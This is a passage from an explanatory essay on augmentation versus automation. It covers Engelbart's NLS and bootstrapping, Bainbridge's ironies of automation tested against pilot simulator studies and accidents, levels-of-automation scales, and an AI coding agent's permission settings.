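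The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* calls this strategy "bootstrapping" and credits it with a multiplier effect. Engelbart (2003), in *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, extended the idea to organisations. An organisation's A activity is its main work, its B activity improves that work, and its C activity improves how it makes improvements. A law firm's A activity would be advising clients, its B activity might be finding a better way to prepare memos, and its C activity might be discussing with other firms how to test such changes. Engelbart thought competitors could share C activity because it benefits all of them.

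In bootstrapping, later tools must either take more work to build or help less than earlier ones. Suppose instead that each new tool took the same amount of work and made the team 20% faster. If the first tool took a year, the second would take ten months and the third a little over eight. The infinite series adds up to 1/(1 − 1/1.2), or six years, after which the team would be infinitely fast, which no team has managed.

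On 9 December 1968, Engelbart and the 17 researchers working with him demonstrated the system they had built, NLS (oN-Line System), to about 1,000 computer professionals in San Francisco, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *The Demo*. The 90-minute session was the public debut of the computer mouse. It also included hypertext, in which the user follows links from one piece of text to another. According to DARPA, the Pentagon agency where Licklider had worked, Engelbart's terminal was connected to a computer 30 miles away and the audience watched on a screen 22 feet high. Engelbart and English (1968) list a 96-megabyte disk among the laboratory's equipment in *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect*.

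Engelbart could now do on a screen what he had imagined doing with the stylus. *Dec. 9, 1968*, an article on the demonstration, notes how quickly he moved words, sentences and headings around the page. It also reports that the team practised bootstrapping by using NLS for its daily work, including writing and organising the code for NLS itself. In the *Vannevar Bush Symposium 1995 Closing Panel*, the computer scientist Alan Kay recalled that people using NLS would issue several commands a second.

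When designers demonstrate their own system, they can show that it works and that experts can use it very fast, but not how much better the experts solve problems with it than without it, or whether other people would gain as much. Engelbart had earlier favoured controlled experiments with specially trained subjects. By 1962 he preferred to have the team build the system, because he thought any large gain would be obvious, and to use more scientific methods if no obvious gain appeared after a year or so. This was a quick way to develop a system, but it produced weaker evidence of how much the system helped.

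### The automatic parts of an augmented system

Some readers see augmentation as a rejection of automation. *Douglas Engelbart and the Means to an End* quotes the journalist John Markoff, who called Engelbart's philosophy "in many ways the polar opposite of artificial intelligence" and said that artificial intelligence sought to replace people.

Engelbart's 1962 report doesn't support a sharp contrast between augmentation and automation very well. He defined explicit-artifact processes as ones that run without human intervention, which is almost exactly how Billings later defined automation. He called the next stage in the development of human thought "automated external symbol manipulation", and expected significant gains from "automating the H-LAM/T system". He also listed artificial intelligence among the fields his researchers should borrow from.

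Joe, the user in the fictional scene, even lets the computer take the lead. He wants a name and a precise definition for a new category, so he starts a program that asks him questions that depend on his previous answers. He says the computer is "now in the executive seat". After a little over a minute, it displays two possible names, a memory aid, a list of similar categories and a definition. Although the concept is his, he started the process and he can take the definition apart afterwards, Joe mostly answers questions while the program runs.

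Augmentation can therefore include automation, and the person doesn't have to direct every step. By 2003, Engelbart was distinguishing the two more sharply. He gave printing telephone bills as an example of automation, and said that a shovel and a bulldozer both augment digging because neither works on its own. But a bulldozer also automates most of the digging that many people with shovels used to do. It augments the driver without making the people it replaces more capable.

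Engelbart's framework has a gap. If the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system, a designer can increase it by moving one process after another from the person to the machine. The system may keep getting better until it solves problems that its user doesn't understand. Only the stricter reading of Engelbart's definition, which requires the person to understand more, gives a reason not to call this augmentation.

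In Engelbart's 1962 report, Joe's computer is a less intelligent helper than any person his team would hire, so the team still has to do most of the hard thinking. An AI agent that plans and carries out a long task also takes on much of the executive capability. Its user can get a good result while understanding very little of how it came about, a problem that was remote in 1962.

### Tricycles and bicycles

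Another objection is that Engelbart asked too much of his users. NLS was harder to learn than the later graphical interfaces that most people ended up using. Training was one of his four means of augmentation from the start. He thought some projects would have to rule out extensive retraining, while others might accept years of it, very expensive equipment or even special drugs. A system that takes years to learn may be excellent for a laboratory, but it doesn't help the many people who never start learning it.

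Engelbart replied that ease of use and performance are different goals. A tricycle is easier for a beginner, but learning to ride a bicycle is well worth the effort. He was disappointed to learn that a website for finding information had withheld some of its more powerful search tools because test users found them hard to use. He asked whether anyone still aspired to "serious amateur or pro status in knowledge work".

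Some of the people who made computers easy to use have conceded part of this. *simplified to standstill* (2020) quotes Larry Tesler, who worked on interfaces at Xerox and Apple. Tesler thought it fair to say that designers had made computers so easy to learn that most people never bothered to learn anything that would give them more power. Kay compared modern computing to riding a bicycle with training wheels that nobody tries to take off because nobody has noticed them.

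The design podcast 99% Invisible takes the other side, suggesting that without people like Steve Jobs, only a few people might be riding bicycles while the rest would be too intimidated to get on wheels at all. Engelbart's distinction doesn't fully answer this, because nobody reaches high performance on a system they never start using. But it does show that a product's popularity with beginners is poor evidence of how much an experienced user can do with it.

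Designers don't always have to choose between a system that is easy to learn and one that is fast to use. Kay planned to start children on something simple and lead them up to the speed of NLS. *Should Computers Be Easy To Use?* (2023) describes programming systems that work in a similar way, starting learners at a low level of abstraction and gradually introducing more. But learning still takes time, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much a person will use the system. If a system takes 100 hours to learn and then saves six minutes in every hour of work, the user recovers the learning time after 1,000 hours of use. That takes a full-time user about six months. Someone who uses the system for an hour a week needs 19 years, and may be better off with a simpler one.

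## Bainbridge's ironies of automation and the evidence for them

Engelbart wanted to build better tools for a person who stayed at the centre of the work. Designers of industrial plants and airliners more often tried to remove the person from the work, while keeping an operator on hand in case something went wrong. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this leaves the operator with a harder job than before and takes away the practice needed to do it.

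Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London. She wrote mainly about process plants, such as nuclear reactors, and took some examples from the cockpit. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what you would expect. Her paper is five pages long and contains no experiment of her own, so its conclusions depend on whether each step of the argument is true.

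Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which is mostly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. To take over, operators need up-to-date knowledge of the process and skills that fade without use. Monitoring requires more sustained attention than people can manage, and operators must also judge a machine that engineers installed because it does the job better than people do. She concluded that the best automated systems may require the most operator training.

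### What designers leave to the operator

Bainbridge wrote that designers who try to remove the operator may think of people as unreliable and inefficient. But designers make errors too, and she thought their errors could be a major source of operating problems. She had no figures because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) discuss a more recent example in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. Boeing put software in its 737 MAX to smooth out the differences from earlier 737s, and pilots and airlines didn't know it existed. The software forced the nose down on two flights, and both aircraft crashed.

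A designer who tries to remove the operator also leaves that person "an arbitrary collection of tasks", the ones the designer couldn't think how to automate. Licklider had made much the same complaint about SAGE. Bainbridge divides these tasks into two groups, monitoring the automatic system and responding when it goes wrong, either by taking over or by calling someone more experienced.

Hollnagel and Dekker criticise what they call the substitution principle, the assumption that a designer can swap a machine for a person without side effects. They say Bainbridge didn't address it explicitly, although much of her argument explains why it fails. Swapping works for parts that don't interact, but an operator's tasks affect one another. Someone who adjusts a valve all day learns how the plant behaves, and loses that chance to learn when a machine takes over the valve.

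Some automation does remove the operator. Passenger lifts used to have attendants, but almost none do now. A faulty lift can stop and wait for a technician, so nobody inside needs to know how to run it. Bainbridge's premise that people will remain applies best to systems that can't stop safely or cheaply, such as an aircraft in flight. She had other reasons to expect people to stay, including that some automation costs more than the product justifies and that the public won't accept high-risk systems without a person in them. These reasons are weaker than the technical one because prices and public attitudes can change.

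### Skills that fade without practice

Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overcorrect and make the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may become inexperienced again, because physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. Knowledge fades too, which she illustrated by asking readers to think of a school subject they had passed an exam in and hadn't thought about since.

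Operators also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than average at a time when they have less. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators wouldn't have those skills.

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. They flew first with the autopilot, then by hand while following a flight director, which displays the control movements to make, and then by hand without it. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all of these systems off.

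The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. On the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot, 11 of 48 when flying by hand with the flight director, and 7 of 48 by hand without it. These differences weren't statistically significant. The pilots had more trouble in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing, when they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other.

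The pilots' mental skills had declined much more. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacon. Only one pilot finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and six then flew the wrong heading. They had lost track of where they were and what came next, but nearly all of them had tuned the beacon correctly, so they still remembered how to use the equipment.

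The researchers also introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have warned of them. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. The pilots could still notice a fault but were much less reliable at diagnosing it.

Because Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, they can't show directly that anyone got worse. A pilot who navigates badly may have forgotten how or may never have been good at it. All 16 pilots remembered considerable training in beacon navigation, so forgetting is the more likely explanation for that skill. Casner and colleagues describe an older study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer did test for loss. They trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and then retested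 them. The pilots' hand-eye skills had mostly survived, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

A finer measurement supports Bainbridge's claim about physical skill, though the evidence so far might make it look too strong. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann compared 126 pilots. A European airline had picked them at random, which matters because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar reanalysed the same flights in *Stirring the Pot* (2018) and described the task. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, in gusty wind and low cloud, and the pilots had to follow the radio guidance to the runway by hand.

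| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average flight hours | Average landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted a pilot's accuracy better than total flight hours or time since flight school. Because each fleet had both captains and first officers, age alone can't easily explain the difference. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 7 of 27 long-haul captains went outside the limits of the licensing test, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers.

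The fleets also flew different aircraft, the Airbus A320 and the much heavier A340. The researchers reply that Airbus designed the two to handle alike, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A more basic difficulty is that *Flying the Needles* blames automation in its subtitle, though both fleets were highly automated. The pilots differed in how often they landed, and long-haul pilots land less often mainly because their flights are long. The study is good evidence that hand-flying skill fades without practice, but only indirect evidence that automation caused the lack of practice.

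The two sets of results are compatible because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as altitude errors of 300 feet, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations continuously. Pilots with little practice seem to fly by hand less precisely but stay mostly within safe limits. Bainbridge had predicted that precision would decline first. The pilots' understanding of navigation and faults is a greater concern than their hand flying.

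### A current picture of the process

An operator who still has every skill may not know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge thought that people controlling a process keep in mind the predictions and decisions they have made about it, more than the raw readings. As Stephen Casner told the news service Inside Science, "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it." Building it takes time. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas an operator who takes over in an emergency has to act on minimal information.

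The out-of-the-loop problem is researchers' current name for the difficulty of taking over from a machine that you have only been watching. Faded skill and not knowing the system's current state both contribute to it, and they need different remedies. More training helps with faded skill, but even a well-trained operator who has just arrived can fail because they don't know what the system is doing.

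A cruise ship accident shows how this happens. Barry Strauch, who had worked on the case at the US National Transportation Safety Board, recounts it in *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 retrospective with the same main title as Bainbridge's paper. The captain and staff captain gave the ship's automatic navigation system the wrong sea state, and the ship began to wander off course. They raised the system's steering limit to silence the alarms, which allowed even larger turns, and then handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge.

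The second mate knew nothing about these settings. When the turns grew, he switched to manual steering, as operators usually learn to do, but his corrections made the turns even larger. The ship leaned to 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. Bainbridge had predicted almost exactly this sort of oscillation, and that the operator would be unsure whether the system or his own steering was at fault.

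Experimental results are more mixed. Wickens and Kessel found in 1979 that people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automatic one. In driving simulators, according to Strauch, drivers of highly automated cars took considerably longer to brake when another car cut in. But an autopilot can also free a pilot to think. Bainbridge cited a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots reported planning in more depth under autopilot during aircraft emergencies. They reported planning less in abnormal weather, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with it.

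What people do with the attention that automation frees therefore matters, and later researchers compared levels of automation partly to see how much of the work a person needs to keep. The speed of the process also matters, because an operator can take over successfully only if there is time to notice the fault, understand it and act before the damage happens. A slow chemical process may allow several minutes. Bainbridge thought that if a failure takes only seconds, a machine has to respond, because even an operator with a perfect picture of the process could not act in time.

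### Watching for something that rarely happens

In work for the Royal Air Force published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in steps and report an occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour, and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Bainbridge cited this research for her claim that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on something uneventful for more than about half an hour. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible".

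Bainbridge's claim is stronger than Mackworth's figures support. After a 10 per cent drop in detection, people still catch most of what they caught at the start. Mackworth also found that breaks, shorter watches and feedback helped. But his observers knew that more double steps were coming, while an operator might wait years for a particular fault, so the laboratory task could easily understate the problem in a control room.

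Bainbridge also wrote that operators won't monitor a machine effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested something close to this in 1993. Some people monitored automation with constant reliability, and others monitored automation with varying reliability. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant condition were substantially worse at detecting failures. The researchers took this as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently under both conditions.

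That last result complicates Bainbridge's premise that people can't watch for long, because they didn't do badly when watching was their only task. It seems more likely that people with several tasks stop checking the one that appears to run by itself. A designer might then get better monitoring by giving the operator fewer competing tasks, though an operator with almost nothing to do may get bored, as Fitts and colleagues had warned.

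Casner and colleagues also asked their pilots, about every two minutes, what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, 20% of the pilots' thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with about 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. That estimate is very imprecise because there were only 16 pilots (the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8), and the correlation does not show that wandering caused the errors.

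Strauch describes three accidents in which crews had left airspeed to an automatic throttle and failed to notice that the speed was wrong. In 1984 a DC-10 landed in New York 30 knots too fast and ran off the runway. In 2009 a Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam slowed from a selected 144 knots to 107 and crashed. In 2013 a Boeing 777 hit the edge of the runway at San Francisco about 20 knots too slow. Strauch found the repetition remarkable because investigators around the world read accident reports and airlines usually change their training afterwards.

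However, infrequent checking alone doesn't show that someone is complacent, because the errors may not be worth the time it takes to find them. If a check takes one minute and a machine is wrong once in 10,000 times, finding one error takes about 167 hours on average, or a month of full-time work. That is well worth it if the error could crash an aircraft, but probably not if it would misspell a name.

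### Checking a machine that does the job better

Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure that it works. Bainbridge called this "a more serious irony" and saw two problems with it. First, the operator has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which can be complicated when the right values change during a process. Second, a computer can take in more variables and apply its criteria faster and more exactly than a person, so the operator can't follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it's unclear why human judgment should decide whether the computer's decisions are acceptable.

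The 2013 San Francisco accident illustrates the first problem. The pilots had reduced thrust by hand, which caused the automatic throttle to enter a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed. Boeing hadn't told its customers that this could happen, so neither the crew nor their instructors knew about it, and the pilots couldn't check whether the throttle was working as designed.

Bainbridge's second problem is real, but it applies to fewer cases than she suggested, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Similarly, a pilot doesn't need to repeat an autopilot's calculations to see that the aircraft is at the wrong height. In the Amsterdam accident, the crew only had to compare 107 with 144. They could easily have done so, but they failed to look,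 which is a problem of attention.

The impossible cases are those in which the result takes a long time to appear or nobody can recognise a good one. A controller might run a chemical reactor slightly wrong for a month and still produce normal readings every day. Bainbridge suggested that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if these are less efficient. The company then loses some of the advantage it bought the computer for.

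### Why the best automation may need the most training

Operators of a nearly perfect automated system get almost no experience of controlling the plant or thinking about it, unlike operators who deal with alarms all day. Bainbridge therefore suggested, with a "perhaps", that the most successful automated systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training". This follows only if the system still needs somebody to take over when it fails.

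Automation can make a plant safer even if it leaves operators worse at stepping in when something goes wrong, because they have to step in less often. Suppose the operator of an old plant has to step in 100 times a year and, being well practised, fails 1% of the time. That makes one accident a year. The operator of a new plant has to step in only once a year, but is out of practice and fails 30% of the time, so an accident happens about every three years. Training that cut the failure rate to 10% would reduce that to one every ten years. Operators of the old plant got that practice by doing their job, but at the new plant the company has to pay for it.

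Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, apply similar reasoning to people who check work with the help of AI. Bainbridge was also concerned with how the job affects the people who do it. She called it one of the worst types of job, very boring but very responsible, with no chance to acquire the skill that the responsibility demands. She knew of one automated plant where the operators switched to running the process by hand at night unless a manager was there.

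### Air France 447

In 2009 an Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on a night flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing everyone on board. Ice had blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand without reliable speed readings, and they never regained control. According to Strauch, several speed and stall alarms went off at the same time and interfered with the pilots' attempts to find out what was wrong.

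The accident fits Bainbridge's account of taking over very well. The automation handed back the aircraft because something had gone wrong, and the crew had to work out what was happening while also trying to fly. The accident fits her account of monitoring less well, because the alarms made it obvious that there was a fault, and nobody had to spot a silent one at the end of a long watch.

Haslbeck and colleagues cite the crash as a sign of inadequate manual flying skills, but one accident can't show why the skills were inadequate. The pilots might have lost them through disuse, never learned to fly by hand at cruising height with false speed readings, or had the skills but been unable to use them amid the alarms. More ordinary hand flying would help with the first problem but might do little for the other two.

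Casner and colleagues gave their 16 pilots a similar fault, blocking the system that measures airspeed. Fifteen of them got slow enough or steep enough to set off the stall warning. Half the pilots had at most two warnings before they resolved the problem, while the other half had between 4 and 13. Very experienced crews evidently find this fault difficult. But all of these pilots had spent most of their careers in automated aircraft, so the study has no comparison group without that history. We also can't learn from a crash how many other crews recovered from the same fault, or how many accidents autopilots have prevented.

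### Her remedies and where they fail

Bainbridge's remedy for poor monitoring was to give the operator alarms, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". But she recognized that somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working, and that too many flashing red lights confuse people. Operators can also misinterpret alarms. When an oil pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, alarms alerted the control room in Edmonton, Canada, almost at once. The operators took them for signs of a harmless gap in the flow and twice increased the pressure to close it, which pumped more oil out of the hole. The supervisors they called in for help made the same mistake. Strauch reports that a colleague at the site corrected them only after more than 17 hours.

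Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 flight to San Francisco on which an engine lost power and the autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections. When the autopilot reached its limit, it disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The crew recovered only after the forces on the aircraft had pulled the landing gear down and slowed the plane. A system can fail obviously without failing suddenly. An autopilot could keep correcting and still warn the crew how close it was to its limit.

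Automatic shutdown avoids the handover, and Bainbridge recommended it wherever shutting down is simple and cheap, though it can't be used for an aircraft in flight. For failures that take only seconds, she thought engineers must provide a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If they can't, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. For slightly slower failures, operators could gain time with responses they had practised until they could perform them without thinking.

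To preserve skill, Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Some regulators now require some form of recent practice. Gan and Gan report that a licensed American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter, and that an airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days. The pilots' rule doesn't guarantee much skill. The long-haul first officers in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study averaged 2.4 landings a month, or about seven in 90 days, which is more than twice the number the American rule requires.

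Airlines also have reasons not to encourage hand flying, since automation is more accurate and pilots would be flying by hand with passengers aboard. The airline in the San Francisco accident told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible. The FAA began encouraging manual flying in 2013, but according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found three years later that the agency was not in a good position to determine how often pilots flew manually.

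Bainbridge's alternative was to train operators on simulators. A primitive simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Because no instructor can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, she also wanted operators to practise general problem-solving strategies. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. Casner and colleagues found some support for her worry. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better on the three instrument faults than those who didn't, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

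### When the computer only helps

Strauch summarizes the last part of Bainbridge's paper in one short paragraph, but that part is important to the contrast between automation and augmentation. In it, Bainbridge turned from computers that replace the operator to computers that help the operator make decisions. She hoped this help would solve some of the earlier problems, but found that it had ironies too.

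If an operator only carries out a computer's instructions, a machine could do the same job more reliably. Advice leaves the operator a choice, but Bainbridge wrote that people following advice react more slowly than people who can work out the sequence themselves, and get no practice in being "intelligent". Advice can also add work. She cited a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

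Research on memory suggested that people remember information better when they have had to think about what it means. Bainbridge so wondered how much operators would learn about a process from a display clear enough to take in without thinking. The best display for quick reactions might be a poor one for learning what to do when something unusual happens. She presented this as speculation and had no experiment on it.

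Later accidents are at least consistent with Bainbridge's argument. Strauch discusses two airliners that hit mountains, near Kathmandu in 1992 and near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Both had displays that saved pilots from calculating where they were heading, and both crews lost track of their position while trying to sort out a problem through the navigation computer. Strauch thinks crews in less automated aircraft would probably have caught the errors. But he also credits newer displays and warnings of nearby terrain with greatly reducing accidents of this kind, so a display may prevent more crashes than it causes even if it weakens a pilot's own sense of position.

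By Engelbart's stricter standard, a display like that would augment the pilot only if it increased the pilot's understanding, however many crashes it prevented. Bainbridge's question applies to augmentation as much as to automation, because something that makes a person more effective today can remove the effort that would have made them more capable.

Designers can also let the computer take over some decisions when the operator is busy. In one experiment Bainbridge described, the computer stepped in when one task was waiting if the operator was controlling by hand, or when three were waiting if an autopilot was on. But Sinaiko had observed that operators were willing to let a computer do most of the assigning when the load was light, and overrode it much more often when the load was heavy. Operators also need to know which tasks the computer is handling, or they run into the same trouble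 as a human team whose members aren't sure who is responsible for what.

### What remained unresolved

Strauch was writing more than three decades after Bainbridge, and airline accidents had become much rarer. Around 1983, the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year. When Strauch wrote, its most recent fatal ones were in 2013 and 2009. He thought the decline was probably real, and attributed it partly to more reliable equipment, better procedures and training, and closer oversight. Automation, including systems that warn pilots of terrain and other aircraft, also contributed.

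He nevertheless considered the ironies unresolved, because crews were still making the errors Bainbridge had described. This is consistent with the fall in accidents, since automation can prevent many accidents and also make the remaining ones more likely to involve a person who couldn't take over. Accident reports alone can't establish automation's net effect, because they don't show how many accidents would have happened without it.

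Strauch added ironies that Bainbridge hadn't discussed, one of which is that automation can hide a weakness the operator has had from the start. The captain of a small airliner that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed his first flight test both as a first officer and as a captain, partly because of trouble with instrument approaches. He usually let the autopilot fly them. On the accident flight, the autopilot held the path correctly, but he had to control the airspeed himself, in cloud and light snow, and he let it fall until the aircraft stalled.

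Strauch expected the problems to last as long as automated systems can fail in ways nobody anticipated, since the public and regulators will want a person available when that happens. He was more critical of designers, who kept adding functions that operators didn't need and couldn't master with the training they got. Companies have little financial reason to provide more training than regulators require, because it costs money without bringing in revenue. A 2013 FAA review found that in many cases pilots were teaching themselves to use the automation, unsupervised, on regular flights.

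## Types and levels of automation

Designers who accept Bainbridge's ironies still have to decide how much to automate. The Fitts list helps them decide whether a person or a machine should do a task, but most real designs involve both. The machine may propose an action for the person to approve, or act while the person watches. Researchers describe these arrangements by their level of automation, which is how far the machine acts without the person, from fully manual to fully automatic.

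### The ten levels

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how a person could remotely control an underwater vehicle's mechanical arms and sensors to find, recover and handle objects. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres a second in seawater, so an operator who communicates with the vehicle by sound from three kilometres away waits four seconds to see the effect of each movement. Because of this delay, it makes sense to let the vehicle act on its own for some tasks, and the scale describes how much it does by itself.

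| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, until the person hands over a finished plan | Makes every decision |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options | Chooses one |
| 3 | Helps to work out the options and suggests one | Chooses, and can ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Carries it out or doesn't |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
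| 6 | Selects an action and carries it out after allowing time for a veto | Can stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Reads the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report | May hear nothing |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | Nothing |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is large because the machine no longer needs a person's approval to act. A contract program at level 5 would sign once the lawyer agreed, while one at level 6 might sign on Friday unless the lawyer objected. From level 7 to level 9, the machine does the same work and only its reporting changes. The numbers just rank the levels, so there's no reason to think that level 8 is twice as automatic as level 4.

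### Four functions, each with its own level

A single number doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. Two programs can both wait for permission to act, even if one has gathered and interpreted all the evidence and the other has left that to the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided a task into four functions and gave each its own level. They also reworded the scale slightly. In their version, the computer gives no help at level 1, narrows the options to a few at level 3, and ignores the person at level 10.

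Acquiring information covers sensing and sorting raw data. A program for air traffic controllers might highlight the aircraft that need attention, or go further and hide the rest. Analysing information means working out what the data imply, such as predicting where an aircraft will be in five minutes and drawing a line on the screen to show it.

The ten levels best describe the function of selecting a decision. Parasuraman and colleagues assign level 4 to a cockpit warning to pull up, since the pilot can ignore it. They assign level 7 to a combat aircraft system that takes control if the pilot doesn't respond. The remaining function is carrying out the decision, and their example is a photocopier that sorts and staples pages as well as copying them.

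These functions follow a simple account of how people handle information, in which they perceive something, interpret it, decide what to do and then act. Parasuraman and colleagues conceded that psychologists would find this much too simple, but thought it was good enough for design. Its main advantage is that each function can be automated to a different level. A hospital could let a program diagnose a patient by itself and leave the treatment to the doctor, or have the doctor make the diagnosis, which would then automatically trigger a standard treatment.

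### How a designer chooses the levels

Parasuraman and colleagues also set out a design procedure. The designer takes one function, picks a possible level for it and asks how well people would perform with a system like that. They gave four criteria for human performance:

- **Mental workload.** Automation usually reduces it, but can add to it if the operator has to type in instructions at the busiest moment.
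- **Situation awareness.** People tend to notice changes less when somebody or something else makes them.
- **Complacency.** The risk is greatest with a machine that is very reliable but not perfect.
- **Skill.** People can lose the ability to make a decision as well as the ability to carry it out.

In one example, research shows that people do better with level 4 automation than by hand, but worse above level 6. The designer would then consider only levels 4 to 6.

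The designer next asks how reliable the automation is and how much risk its errors pose. An unreliable program may still be useful at level 2, where the person sees all the options, but dangerous at level 7. The risk depends on how likely an error is as well as how much harm it would do. When the risk is low, a high level may be fine. When a mistake could kill someone, a high level makes sense mainly if a person wouldn't have time to respond. The designer then repeats these steps for the other functions, revising earlier choices where necessary.

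Parasuraman and colleagues overstated what the model can do when they called it "an objective basis for making such choices". A higher level of automation may reduce both workload and situation awareness, and the procedure gives designers no way to weigh one against the other. Two careful designers could therefore follow every step and choose different levels. The procedure is better as a checklist, because it makes designers consider people's performance before the price.

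### Air traffic control as a worked example

Parasuraman and colleagues applied the procedure to future air traffic control. They recommended high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, as long as the systems prove reliable. For example, a program could predict the paths of all the aircraft in an area and show the controller which two will come too close.

For decisions, they accepted high levels only where the risk is low. Otherwise they would stop at level 4, where the computer suggests one solution but doesn't carry it out. If two aircraft are converging, the computer can suggest that one climb, but the controller decides whether to give the instruction.

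Some designers will automate risky decisions anyway. For them, Parasuraman and colleagues recommended only a moderate level of automation for carrying the decision out, so that a person still takes part. Suppose the computer chooses the climb and the controller has to send it to the pilot. While sending it, the controller may notice a third aircraft in the way, but this depends on how much attention they give the task.

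All the recommended levels are upper limits, so designers don't have to automate up to them where nobody would gain from it. The human performance criteria show how much automation people can work with safely, but a designer might want less for other reasons, such as cost or the difficulty of fitting a new system to old equipment.

Parasuraman and colleagues conceded that full automation can be justified if no person ever has to step in. Most of their criteria then stop mattering, since someone who never takes over doesn't need situation awareness or practice. But the machine has to handle both known and unforeseen faults, and they thought this was beyond most systems of the time. A passenger lift can respond to a fault nobody foresaw by stopping. A company that keeps an operator on duty just in case can't justify full automation this way, because it still expects someone to step in if needed.

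### An AI coding agent under two settings

Users can often change how much an AI coding agent does alone by changing its permissions. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug that sometimes charges customers twice. Under one setting, the agent can read files freely but has to ask before it changes a file or runs a command. Under the other, it makes the changes, runs the tests and reports at the end. The levels in the table are rough judgments, because the scale works better for decisions than for the other functions.

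| Function | What the agent does | Asks first | Works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Searches the code and reads error messages | 7 | 7 |
| Analysing information | Works out what causes the double charge | 7 | 7 |
| Selecting a decision | Chooses a fix | 5 | 7 |
| Carrying it out | Changes the files and runs the tests | 5 | 7 |

The permission setting affects only the last two functions. Under either setting, the agent chooses which files to read and works out what went wrong. If the agent never opened the file in which a second program retries failed payments, the programmer probably won't learn that from a request to approve the fix, and may have little basis for deciding whether to approve it.

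The air traffic control recommendations apply fairly well to the programmer's agent. The programmer could let it work alone on a copy of the code, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, but have it only suggest changes to the live payment system.

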